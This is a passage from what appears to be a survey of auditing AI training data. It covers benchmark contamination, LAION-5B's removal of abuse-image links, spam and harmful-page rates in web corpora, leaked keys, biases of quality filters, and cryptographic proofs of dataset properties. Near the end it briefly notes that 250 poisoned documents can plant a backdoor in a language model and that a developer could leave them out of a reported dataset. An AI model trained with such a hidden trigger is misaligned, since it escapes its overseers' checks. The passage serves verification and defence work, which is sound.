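To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned without the reworded questions. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the version trained without those questions got worse with further training. The result suggests that a tester can't correct a score just by dropping the questions that have duplicates, since scores on the remaining questions may also be too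 high.

### A coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned

Many developers disclose only part of their training data, as Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*. Outsiders then can't search the corpus for test questions, but they can try to get the model to reproduce them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an attempt. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model has to repair a fault in one of twelve open-source programs. The reference answer is the programmers' original repair. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could see the reference answer, so another model checked that it had not given too much away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details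 of the task description. Google's model did so after seeing only a task's identification number.

OpenAI gives examples but no count of the tasks each model had memorised, so the effect on the models' scores is unclear. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same, partly because many of the tests also rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which showed fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

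Several of the memorised repairs were to Django, a popular framework for building websites. A coding assistant ought to be able to work with Django, so its developer has good reason to include the repairs in the corpus. They count as contamination only because somebody later turned them into a test.

### What a timestamp on the corpus can prove

Dates can sometimes rule out contamination without a search. Suppose a developer publishes a corpus's Merkle root in a trustworthy public log in June 2023, and researchers write a new set of exam questions that autumn. Nobody can have copied the questions into the corpus, because adding them would have changed the root. The same reasoning rules out paraphrases and translations, which searches for shared text would miss. It also works for a secret corpus, since the developer has to publish only the root.

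The searches by Xu and colleagues fit this pattern. GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023. Xu and colleagues found none of its questions in the Pile or DCLM-baseline, whose text is older, but found 4 in the January 2025 crawl and 9 in the next one. The January crawl also contained 3 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Xu and colleagues relied on the dates the curators stated. With a timestamped root, an outsider would not have to take a curator's word for the date.

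A timestamp on the benchmark is less useful, because it shows only that the questions existed by a certain day, and the argument depends on when anyone could first have copied them. For a public exam, the date students sat it is good evidence of that. But many benchmarks reuse older material. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, yet 5.9% of the questions that Xu and colleagues sampled were already in the Pile, which stops in 2020. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but one of its tasks depends on a feature that Django's programmers added in 2022. A corpus with a root from 2023 would be older than the benchmark and could still contain the answer. Benchmark makers could help by recording the source of each question and the date that source first appeared.

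A timestamp on the pretraining corpus, however early, does not cover data added in later training stages. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. The Olmo team had been reporting scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the mistake. To use the argument, a developer needs a root for the data from every stage, and every root must be older than the questions. Even then, a published root does not prove that the developer trained on those data and nothing else.

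Benchmark makers can also try to keep their questions out of future training data. OpenAI recommends password-protecting files and adding a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for when they filter their data. The string doesn't help if a blog quotes a question without it.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures, published by the German non-profit LAION. In early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues warned that an attacker could replace the pictures behind such links, LAION computed hashes of the pictures. Some links already led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION hashed these too, so any unaltered copy a trainer downloaded would have passed the hash check.

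In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 working links to suspected child abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. Viewing or downloading such images is a crime in many countries, so LAION searched for them using hashes of abuse images that child-protection organisations had already identified. The Internet Watch Foundation supplied 2.2 million hashes, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection 14 million, and Thiel another 3,114 (LAION, 2024). LAION compared these with its own hashes and removed every link that matched, without opening any of them. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report.

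Without the 2023 hashes, LAION would have had to download the pictures again to find the matches, and many had probably disappeared by then.

The number of links LAION found depended heavily on which lists it used. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the Internet Watch Foundation's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to more than the total of 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list. Without Thiel's list, LAION would have found at most 1,147 links, about half the total.

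LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to material that its partners knew about in July 2024, because many of the links were probably dead. The dataset could have contained more illegal images, because the comparison would miss any image that nobody had reported, and any known image that someone had resized, since resizing changes the hash. The revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, is therefore clean only relative to the lists of July 2024, and someone would have to repeat the comparison with newer lists.

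Publishing a list of every deleted record helps when the fault is a wrong label, but in LAION's case it would have given people a directory of abuse images. LAION also deleted links to pictures that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words, which brought the total removed to about 65 million. People with the old version can delete whatever is missing from the new one, but anyone who compares the two to find the abuse images faces about 29,000 other links for each one that matched.

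The old hashes also protect people who use the new dataset. A trainer who accepts only pictures that match the hashes will train only on pictures that LAION has compared with the lists.

Private pictures are harder to find this way, because no organisation keeps a list of everyone's family photographs. A researcher at Human Rights Watch gave LAION a list of 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but as a precaution it removed every link on the list that was in the dataset.

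### Spam in Chinese corpora

Spam is also hard to list, because spammers keep changing their wording. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, therefore started from the phrases a corpus repeats. They took a small sample of each corpus and ran a program that builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining characters that often occur together, so that a stock phrase from spam pages becomes a single entry. An AI model then used web search results to sort the entries into normal content and five kinds of "pollution" (adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and odd fragments). In a test, using a 0.25% sample made the audit 148 times faster and gave category figures within about 4% of those for the full corpus.

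Across eleven open corpora, the polluted share ranged from 0.5% in WuDao to 83% in the Chinese part of OSCAR, where adult content made up most of it. In mC4 it was 25%, nearly all of it gambling. Zhang and colleagues also audited one Common Crawl snapshot a year:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollution | 35% | 62% | 63% | 35% | 38% | 80% |
| Adult content | 25% | 55% | 56% | 28% | 31% | 69% |

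Zhang and colleagues based these percentages only on vocabulary entries with at least three Chinese characters, weighted by how often each one occurred, so they are not shares of pages or of all text. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so the measure leaves out much ordinary prose and gives more weight to stock phrases. The gaming category includes the title of the popular game *Honor of Kings*, and the video category includes "watch online", both of which also appear on respectable pages. Still, these two categories made up less than nine of the 80 percentage points in 2026, so they don't explain the high total.

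The five cleanest corpora were all below 1%. Their curators had collected Chinese text specifically, chosen trusted sources or filtered for quality. Choosing text by its origin may therefore reduce spam, though the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of the filters. A fixed list of banned words would help less, since 96% of the polluted entries appeared in only one of the eleven corpora. Some harmful phrases also consist of harmless parts. For example, the Chinese for "Philippines" followed by an expression that can mean "apply for a PhD" is the name of a gambling brand.

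### Harmful pages and the choice of classifier

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, examined a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They instructed GPT-4o to distinguish pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports about violence or medical advice on eating disorders. GPT-4o classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as harmful, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. Pages that only discussed a harmful subject made up 3.4% of the Common Crawl pages, 6.8% in C4 and 10.6% in FineWeb. FineWeb had much less harmful sexual content than Common Crawl, but almost twice the share of harmful pages on subjects such as suicide and extreme dieting.

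To check the method, two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand. Mendu and colleagues compared several classifiers with their labels, giving the same instructions to each of the four language models:

| Classifier | Share of harmful pages it found | Share of its flagged pages that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 87% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 55% | 76% |
| Perspective API, a commercial service | 51% | 80% |
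| Gemma 2 27B | 23% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 3% | 50% |

The table shows how much a reported rate can depend on the classifier. It is not a fair comparison of the models, because Mendu and colleagues wrote the instructions for GPT-4o.

The 87% may also be too high for ordinary web pages, because the 491 pages were chosen to include many harmful and borderline ones. Suppose 2% of a million pages are harmful. A classifier that finds 79% of them flags 15,800. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pages, that adds 19,600. The auditor would report that 3.5% of the pages are harmful, when more than half of the flagged pages are harmless.

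Earlier work had found large differences between methods. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. The detectors flagged 5.2%, 4.0% and 6.4% of the pages, but often picked out different ones. The third detector flagged any page with at least three matches to a list of offensive terms. Requiring only one match would have raised its rate to 17.8%, and requiring ten would have cut it to 1.2%. An audit report that states a rate should therefore name the classifier, the threshold and the version of the corpus.

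All these rates come from samples, which can miss small clusters of harmful pages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed an entire 1.5-terabyte collection in Italian, German, Swiss German and French, and most searches took milliseconds. A full index removes sampling error, but auditors still have to know what to search for.

### Personal details and working keys

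Phone numbers and e-mail addresses have recognisable formats, so a program can search for them. Elazar and colleagues estimated that mC4-en, the largest corpus in their survey, contained 200 million e-mail addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. When they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, 92 of the e-mail addresses and 66 of the phone numbers were genuine.

Passwords and access keys allow a more conclusive test, because a program can try them. Ayrey reports that Truffle Security scanned 187 million files in public Hugging Face datasets, tested the keys it found, and looked only at details such as the size of a database, without reading the contents. The company sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it benefits from alarming results. Of the 8,594 working database logins, many seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects. Others gave access to more important systems, including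 a database connected to a US defence contractor.

One of the keys came from a person who had pasted some code into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and people had since made about 18 copies of it.

The scan also found 237 Hugging Face keys that let their holders change files on the site. Anyone who found one in a dataset could have used it to tamper with the owner's other datasets.

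## Value judgements in filtering and selection

Few people would object to a filter that removes abuse images or gambling spam. Filters for "quality" are easier to dispute, because they also discard pages that are legal, readable and true.

### How a quality classifier works

A developer chooses examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles, and takes a random sample of ordinary web pages for comparison. Software turns each document into numbers, and the developer trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold and discards the pages that score below it.

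If the classifier is ideal and the two groups are the same size, the score of a page $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are how common such a page is among the good examples and on the web. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose one kind of page makes up 10 in every million good examples and 10 in every million web pages. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up 2 in a million good examples but only 0.1 in a million web pages. It scores 0.95, although it is five times rarer among the good examples.

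The developer makes judgements in choosing the examples, setting the threshold, and choosing the tests used to decide which filter is best. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained identical models of about seven billion parameters on text from different filters. They tested the models on 53 tasks, including a core set of 22, and scaled the results so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

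| Examples of good text | Pages kept | Core tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written answers and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| Web pages popular on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| A mixture like GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 |

The best examples were texts that answer questions, rather than encyclopedia articles, and most of the tests also require answering questions. Keeping 10% of pages gave the best result on the core tasks, while keeping 15% did slightly better on the full set. Li and colleagues kept 10% for their published corpus, DCLM-baseline.

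Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used written instructions instead of examples. They had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". They chose school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores, and the pages it scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu. The classifier scored 82% on a standard measure of accuracy, but this measures agreement with Llama 3's scores, not with teachers' judgements.

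### Two thresholds, two valid signatures

Suppose a developer has a million health pages with educational scores from 0 to 5:

| Kind of page | Below 2 | 2 | 3 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and hospital websites | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Patients' forums | 120,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

A threshold of 3 keeps 410,000 of the million pages, with 2.4% of those kept coming from forums. A threshold of 2 keeps 780,000, with 10.3% from forums. For each corpus, the developer logs the Merkle root of the original million pages, the classifier's hash, the threshold and the Merkle root of the filtered corpus, then signs the log. Both logs are accurate and both signatures are valid. The stricter corpus may suit a model that answers exam questions, and the looser one may suit a model that has to understand how patients describe their symptoms.

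FineWeb-Edu has two versions. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In an early study of these judgements, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined the filter used to select training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3's developers had used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as the filter's examples of good text. The researchers rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers.

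Articles from larger schools and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher on average. Each effect was small. Doubling local house prices, for instance, went with a rise of one percentage point. But by the study's estimates, the combined effects would put a school newspaper in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees about 11 points above one in a fully rural county where 20% do and houses cost a quarter as much. The measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter could have a larger effect. For example, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

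The filter may have scored articles from well-funded schools higher because their students write better. Gururangan and colleagues could not rule this out, but they compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets did not differ significantly in score. In 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the question a student had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction. The filter was evidently good at recognising formal published prose, which helps to remove menus and spam but doesn't separate true reports from false ones.

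Later studies cast some doubt on whether Wikipedia was to blame. Deas and colleagues found no greater tendency to discard African American English in three filters, two of which used Wikipedia among their examples of good text. *AboutMe* (2024), which used website authors' descriptions of themselves, reports that quality filters favour some topics, and therefore the people whose work involves them, and that language identifiers can miss English written in Asia.

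### Which captioned pictures a CLIP filter removed

Image corpora are often filtered differently, by how closely each caption matches its picture. Software can measure this using CLIP, an OpenAI model that computes embeddings for both pictures and text. The developers of DataComp, a project for comparing image datasets, kept the 30% of pairs with the closest match. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this on 12.8 million pairs and compared the data before and after filtering.

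About 48% of English captions passed the filter, far above the overall rate of 30%. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Hong and colleagues also ran Amazon's recognition software on a sample of 100,000 pictures and found 11,000 with exactly one face. The software labelled 42% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 64% more after. Older women and younger men were among the groups that lost most. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because the filter removed a larger share of groups that were already scarce. The pattern was not universal. When they grouped faces by race with another method, pictures in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often.

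The software's estimates of age, gender and race are less reliable for some groups than for others. The filter may also have worked correctly, if pictures of some groups tend to come from websites with poor captions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't establish the cause. A developer would need to know the cause to choose between writing better captions and replacing CLIP.

### What the scores measure

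An educational score should depend on what a page teaches. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages failed a threshold of 3 before the rewrite and passed it afterwards. Some of the rise may be legitimate, because Llama 3's instructions awarded points for clear and coherent writing, and rewriting can make a page clearer. But a spammer could also raise a page's score by rewriting it this way.

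Students also scored 100 pages using the instructions given to Llama 3. Their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama 3's, but these were the pages whose scores had changed most with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

This sensitivity to style makes trends in the scores hard to interpret. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that the share of FineWeb's tokens scoring at least 3 rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. The web may have become more educational, or more of it may now be in a style that the classifier scores highly.

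In another test of the scores, Nait Saada and colleagues made a filter progressively stricter. Models trained on the filtered data generally did better on a school science test, but with most sets of good examples, they eventually got worse at predicting the good examples themselves. Because of the ratio above, a strict filter selects pages similar to the good examples that are least like the web, and neglects the other good examples.

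Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a criterion for cleaner data, which is that a model trained on it should outperform a model trained on dirty text, even when both are evaluated on dirty text. When they created dirty text by shuffling the words of some documents, less shuffled corpora mostly met this criterion, but corpora selected by a quality classifier did not. They conclude that classifier filtering mainly makes the training data more similar to the tests, and that it is useful because it removes bad text rather than because it finds a small "golden" subset.

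Asking a more specific question can help. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that AI models could be inconsistent when asked to rate a page's overall quality, so it uses separate classifiers for educational, scientific and toxic content. A user can then decide how much each should count.

### The performance defence and its critics

Developers mostly defend their filters by pointing to the performance of the resulting models. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each from FineWeb and its educationally filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu. The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. On this view, the classifier doesn't need to recognise good writing as long as the model becomes more useful. Human taste isn't an obvious alternative, because Li and colleagues found that people's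 judgements of quality were of limited value for choosing training text.

Critics reply that the tests reflect the same preferences as the filters, so it isn't surprising that schoolbook text helps with exam questions. Hong and colleagues object that developers tune image filters to particular test scores without justifying why those scores should define quality. Deas and colleagues made a similar point about language tests and African American English.

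Penedo and colleagues' own measurements support the critics. They report each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make the text as hard to predict, so lower is better.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
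| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter that raised exam scores also more than doubled perplexity on tweets in African American English. A developer who compared the filtered and unfiltered corpora on those tweets alone would have rejected the filter. This doesn't prove that a chatbot trained on FineWeb-Edu would serve these speakers worse, since perplexity measures prediction rather than helpfulness, and later training may reduce the gap. Even if it did serve them worse, the higher exam scores might justify the filter for a school tutor.

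Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, because nobody can take a random sample of everything people have written. They ask developers to document their criteria and reasons, even if the reason is only that a source was available or improved test scores, and to abandon the idea of a general-purpose corpus. Doing so strengthens the performance defence. Penedo and colleagues explain that they chose a threshold of 3 because it gave the best trade-off between scores on knowledge tests and scores on others such as HellaSwag. Anyone who thinks those were the wrong tests can propose another and rerun the comparison. The defence is sound for uses that resemble the tests, but gives little support for other uses.

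### Safety filtering with a stated aim

Developers who filter for safety usually say which value they are serving. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and retrain. Their filter flagged every document with at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed all of these, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared about half.

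Researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about the unwanted topics and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

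Even when a filter's aim is stated, people can disagree about how much harmless text it should remove. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their list included words as common as "pathogen". A page about preventing malaria could easily contain two such terms, so the developer of a medical assistant might prefer the milder filter throughout. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar choice, in which two classifiers rate each page's risk and the higher rating is used. If each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pages, and their errors were independent, together they would flag almost 4%.

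Some descriptions of filtering are too vague to dispute. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and personal data that was unnecessary or "undesirable on integrity grounds". Without a definition of integrity, outsiders can't tell whether the developers applied that rule sensibly.

### What a signed processing log can show

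In the prototype by Spoczynski and colleagues, the signed record of each processing step includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which fixes the order of the steps. If the software and its operator are honest, an auditor can learn that a particular classifier with a threshold of 3 ran on a particular crawl after duplicates were removed. She can also detect whether the developer applied a different threshold from the one announced.

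Anyone with access to the crawl can rerun the filter and compare the results, but they may not get exactly the same corpus. FineWeb-Edu's scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a page at 2.49 fails and one at 2.51 passes, and different processors can compute slightly different scores for the same page. If the developer publishes the scores, anyone rerunning the filter can confirm that only borderline pages got a different result.

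A signed log of how data was filtered can't show whether the filtering rule was a good one. While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, after deduplicating the removed text separately. The model trained on the removed text did better, and the kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. A signed log would have recorded the original procedure accurately but would not have shown this problem. The researchers found it because they still had the discarded text, and they switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot.

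Most logs also describe whole datasets. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that existing systems either keep detailed histories that nobody can verify or protect logs that leave out what happened to individual records. A curator could build a Merkle tree with one leaf for every page considered, each leaf recording the page's hash, score and outcome. A clinic whose page was missing from a corpus could then ask for its leaf and check it against the signed root. It might learn that the page scored 2.1 against a threshold of 3, but this would not show whether a school-level educational score is a sensible way to judge a clinic's advice.

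### Publishing discarded pages and reasons

One possible remedy for errors like the duplicate-removal mistake is to let other people examine what a filter discards. Li and colleagues published their whole pool of 240 trillion tokens alongside the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-baseline. RedPajama-v2 includes quality scores that its developers mostly did not use to filter the pages, which helped Deas and colleagues compare filters. In the example with a million health pages, an outsider who had the discards could calculate that a threshold of 3 passes 50% of textbook and hospital pages but only 5% of forum pages. As with C4's blocklist, the outsider could not calculate either rate from the finished corpus alone.

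Developers can't publish everything they discard, because it may include illegal images, private information or the documents that a safety filter is meant to keep from people. Many companies also treat their filtering methods as trade secrets. Showing auditors a random sample under controlled access would often be enough. A sample of 3,000 discarded pages has a 95% chance of including at least one page from any given group that makes up a thousandth of the discards. Auditors would need a separate sample for a language as rare in the crawl as Yoruba.

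A developer who picks the sample of discarded pages could leave out the embarrassing ones. To prevent this, the developer can sign a Merkle root of all the discards before the auditor chooses positions in the tree at random. The developer then has to hand over the pages at those positions, with the hashes that prove they belong there. The auditor also needs to check that the kept and discarded pages add up to the original crawl, since a page missing from both lists could never be sampled.

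Published reasons are harder to verify, and Orr's objection that developers tidy them up afterwards applies to filters too. They are most useful when they can turn out to be wrong. A critic cannot test a reason like "We removed low-quality pages". If the developer instead writes "We chose a threshold of 3 because it improved exam scores and did little harm elsewhere", the people who run a patients' forum can ask whether "elsewhere" included descriptions of symptoms. The developer could answer by training small models on data filtered at each threshold and testing them on such descriptions. If the looser filter gives better results and the developer keeps the stricter one anyway, the two sides disagree about whom the model is for.

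## Cryptographic proofs of a dataset's statistical properties

A developer who can't publish a dataset can still prove some facts about it. Suppose a company trains a model on private medical records, and a hospital will buy the model only if half of the records are from women. Showing the hospital the records might break privacy law, but the company can use a cryptographic proof to show that half are from women without revealing any records. Such a proof comes closer to certifying fitness than a signature does, because the hospital learns something about the data's contents.

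### Proving a statement about hidden data

The company is the prover and the hospital is the verifier. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data without revealing them. A Merkle root can be the commitment if the company mixes a random number into each leaf, which prevents anyone from confirming a guess about a record by hashing the guess.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the company runs an agreed calculation on the committed data, such as counting the records marked female, and produces a proof that the answer is correct. The hospital checks the proof and learns nothing about the data beyond the answer. A false answer has a negligible chance of passing, but producing a proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

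In secure two-party computation, two computers calculate with data that neither can read. The company splits each number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each computer. In this example, all sums are remainders after division by 100:

| Record | Marked female (1 = yes) | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 86 |
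| Total | 2 | 34 | 68 |

Each server adds up its own column. The two sums, 34 and 68, make 102, which leaves 2, the number of women. The servers can also compare the total with a requirement and reveal only whether the dataset meets it.

Trusted hardware is faster because it runs the calculation normally. Its signed report gives the result with hashes of the program and its inputs, and the signing key stays inside the chip. The hospital then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack.

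### Attesting a required share

Duddu and colleagues tested ways to prove such a share for small models. The verifier specifies the required share, and the developer hands over the model but keeps the training data private.

The check that takes the least computation examines only the model. The verifier needs its own data from the same population. It draws many samples from this data, some with the required share of women and some without, and trains a model on each. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups of models by their first-layer parameters, and runs the classifier on the developer's model. Training 1,000 of the verifier's models took between 50 minutes and three hours on one graphics processor. The verifier can reuse the classifier for every developer who must meet the same requirement.

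Duddu and colleagues tried this on models that predict income from census records and age from X-rays of hands. Exact shares were hard to distinguish, so for most requirements they accepted any share within ten percentage points. They set the classifier either to accept only 5% of the models that break the requirement or to reject only 5% of those that meet it.

| Data | Required share of women | Compliant models accepted (false acceptances at 5%) | Non-compliant models rejected (false rejections at 5%) |
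|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Census | 20% | 57% | 66% |
| Census | 50% | 14% | 18% |
| Census | 80% | 55% | 58% |
| Census | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| X-rays | 20% | 97% | 97% |
| X-rays | 50% | 43% | 59% |
| X-rays | 80% | 93% | 94% |

The check works perfectly for census data about only one sex, but few regulators would ask for such data. It is nearly useless for data split evenly between the sexes.

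It is also open to cheating. A developer can slightly alter the first layer until the classifier accepts the model, then retrain the other layers to recover any lost accuracy. This attack worked every time on X-ray models with a required share of 50%. Training the classifier on examples of altered models stopped the attack on the X-ray models, but it still worked 35% of the time on census models with a required share of 70%. Duddu and colleagues count the improved classifier as robust, but the 5% limit on false acceptances doesn't hold for the 70% census requirement when a developer is trying to cheat.

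The cryptographic check works on the data themselves. The developer splits the dataset into shares and sends them to two servers run by separate companies. The servers count the women and compare the result with the requirement. They then train a model on the same shares, and the verifier checks that it gives the same outputs as the developer's model. Without this second step, a developer could prove the proportion of women in one dataset and train on another. The developer can't run either server, because each server ends up with a share of the yes-or-no answer, and flipping one share would turn a "no" into a "yes".

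If the servers follow the rules and don't collude, this check is always correct about the recorded share. Counting needs only about 0.01 gigabytes of communication. Training took 18 to 35 minutes and needed 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, even though the census model had only 56 units in its hidden layers.

Duddu and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, in which the classifier screens developers first and the servers run the cryptographic check on doubtful cases. Suppose 100 developers have census data that meet a 50% requirement. With false acceptances fixed at 5%, the classifier passes about 14. The other 86 can appeal, and the cryptographic check clears them all, so the hybrid avoids only 14% of the cryptographic checks. With false rejections fixed at 5%, nobody can appeal, and the verifier instead spot-checks the developers who passed. Of 100 developers whose data did not meet the requirement,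 about 82 would pass the classifier. Spot-checking half of everyone who passed would catch about 41 of these.

### Which data produced the model

Retraining a large language model on secret shares would be far too slow, so researchers have looked for ways to link a model to its training data with less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. In the paper's protocol, the developer fixes the order of the data in advance and gives the verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training.

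The verifier can repeat a few short stretches of training, but repeating all of it would cost too much. For the rest, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. For a text $d$ and a saved model $W$, they calculate

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen texts} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really trained on $d$ between two saved copies, $M$ should jump from one to the next. The verifier can turn this into a limit on how much the developer skipped. Suppose it finds the jump below which 10% of unseen texts fall. If the developer had skipped all the claimed text, about 10% of that text would fall below the same line. If only 4% does, the developer can have skipped at most about 40%.

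Choi and colleagues call these tests heuristic because nobody has proved that they stop every attack. They also acknowledge that any check that takes little compute will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few records. A developer could therefore omit from the dataset it reports the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found were enough to create a backdoor.

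A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would cover every record without revealing any of them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), work on such proofs is still at the stage of early definitions and prototypes.

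*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem smaller by proving only the fine-tuning of adapters, small sets of parameters added to a model whose other parameters stay fixed. The developer commits to the dataset and the training settings. For each step, the software proves that the records came from that dataset and that the update followed those settings, then combines these proofs into one. The developer can also prove that each pass through the data stayed within quotas, such as a limit of 5% on medical records.

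These quotas are upper limits, so a limit on medical records doesn't guarantee that the model was trained on any. Records are also counted by tag, so a medical record tagged "general" doesn't count toward the medical quota. The proof doesn't cover the data used to train the original model. The paper also warrants some caution because its reference list credits Duddu and colleagues' paper to four people, three of whom did not write it.

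ZKPROV leaves out the training steps altogether. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, describe an authority, such as a hospital, that signs a description of a dataset, including a hash of its contents. A company fine-tunes a model and commits to the change in its parameters. For each layer $j$, it calculates

$$B_j = \langle \Delta W_j, v_j \rangle$$

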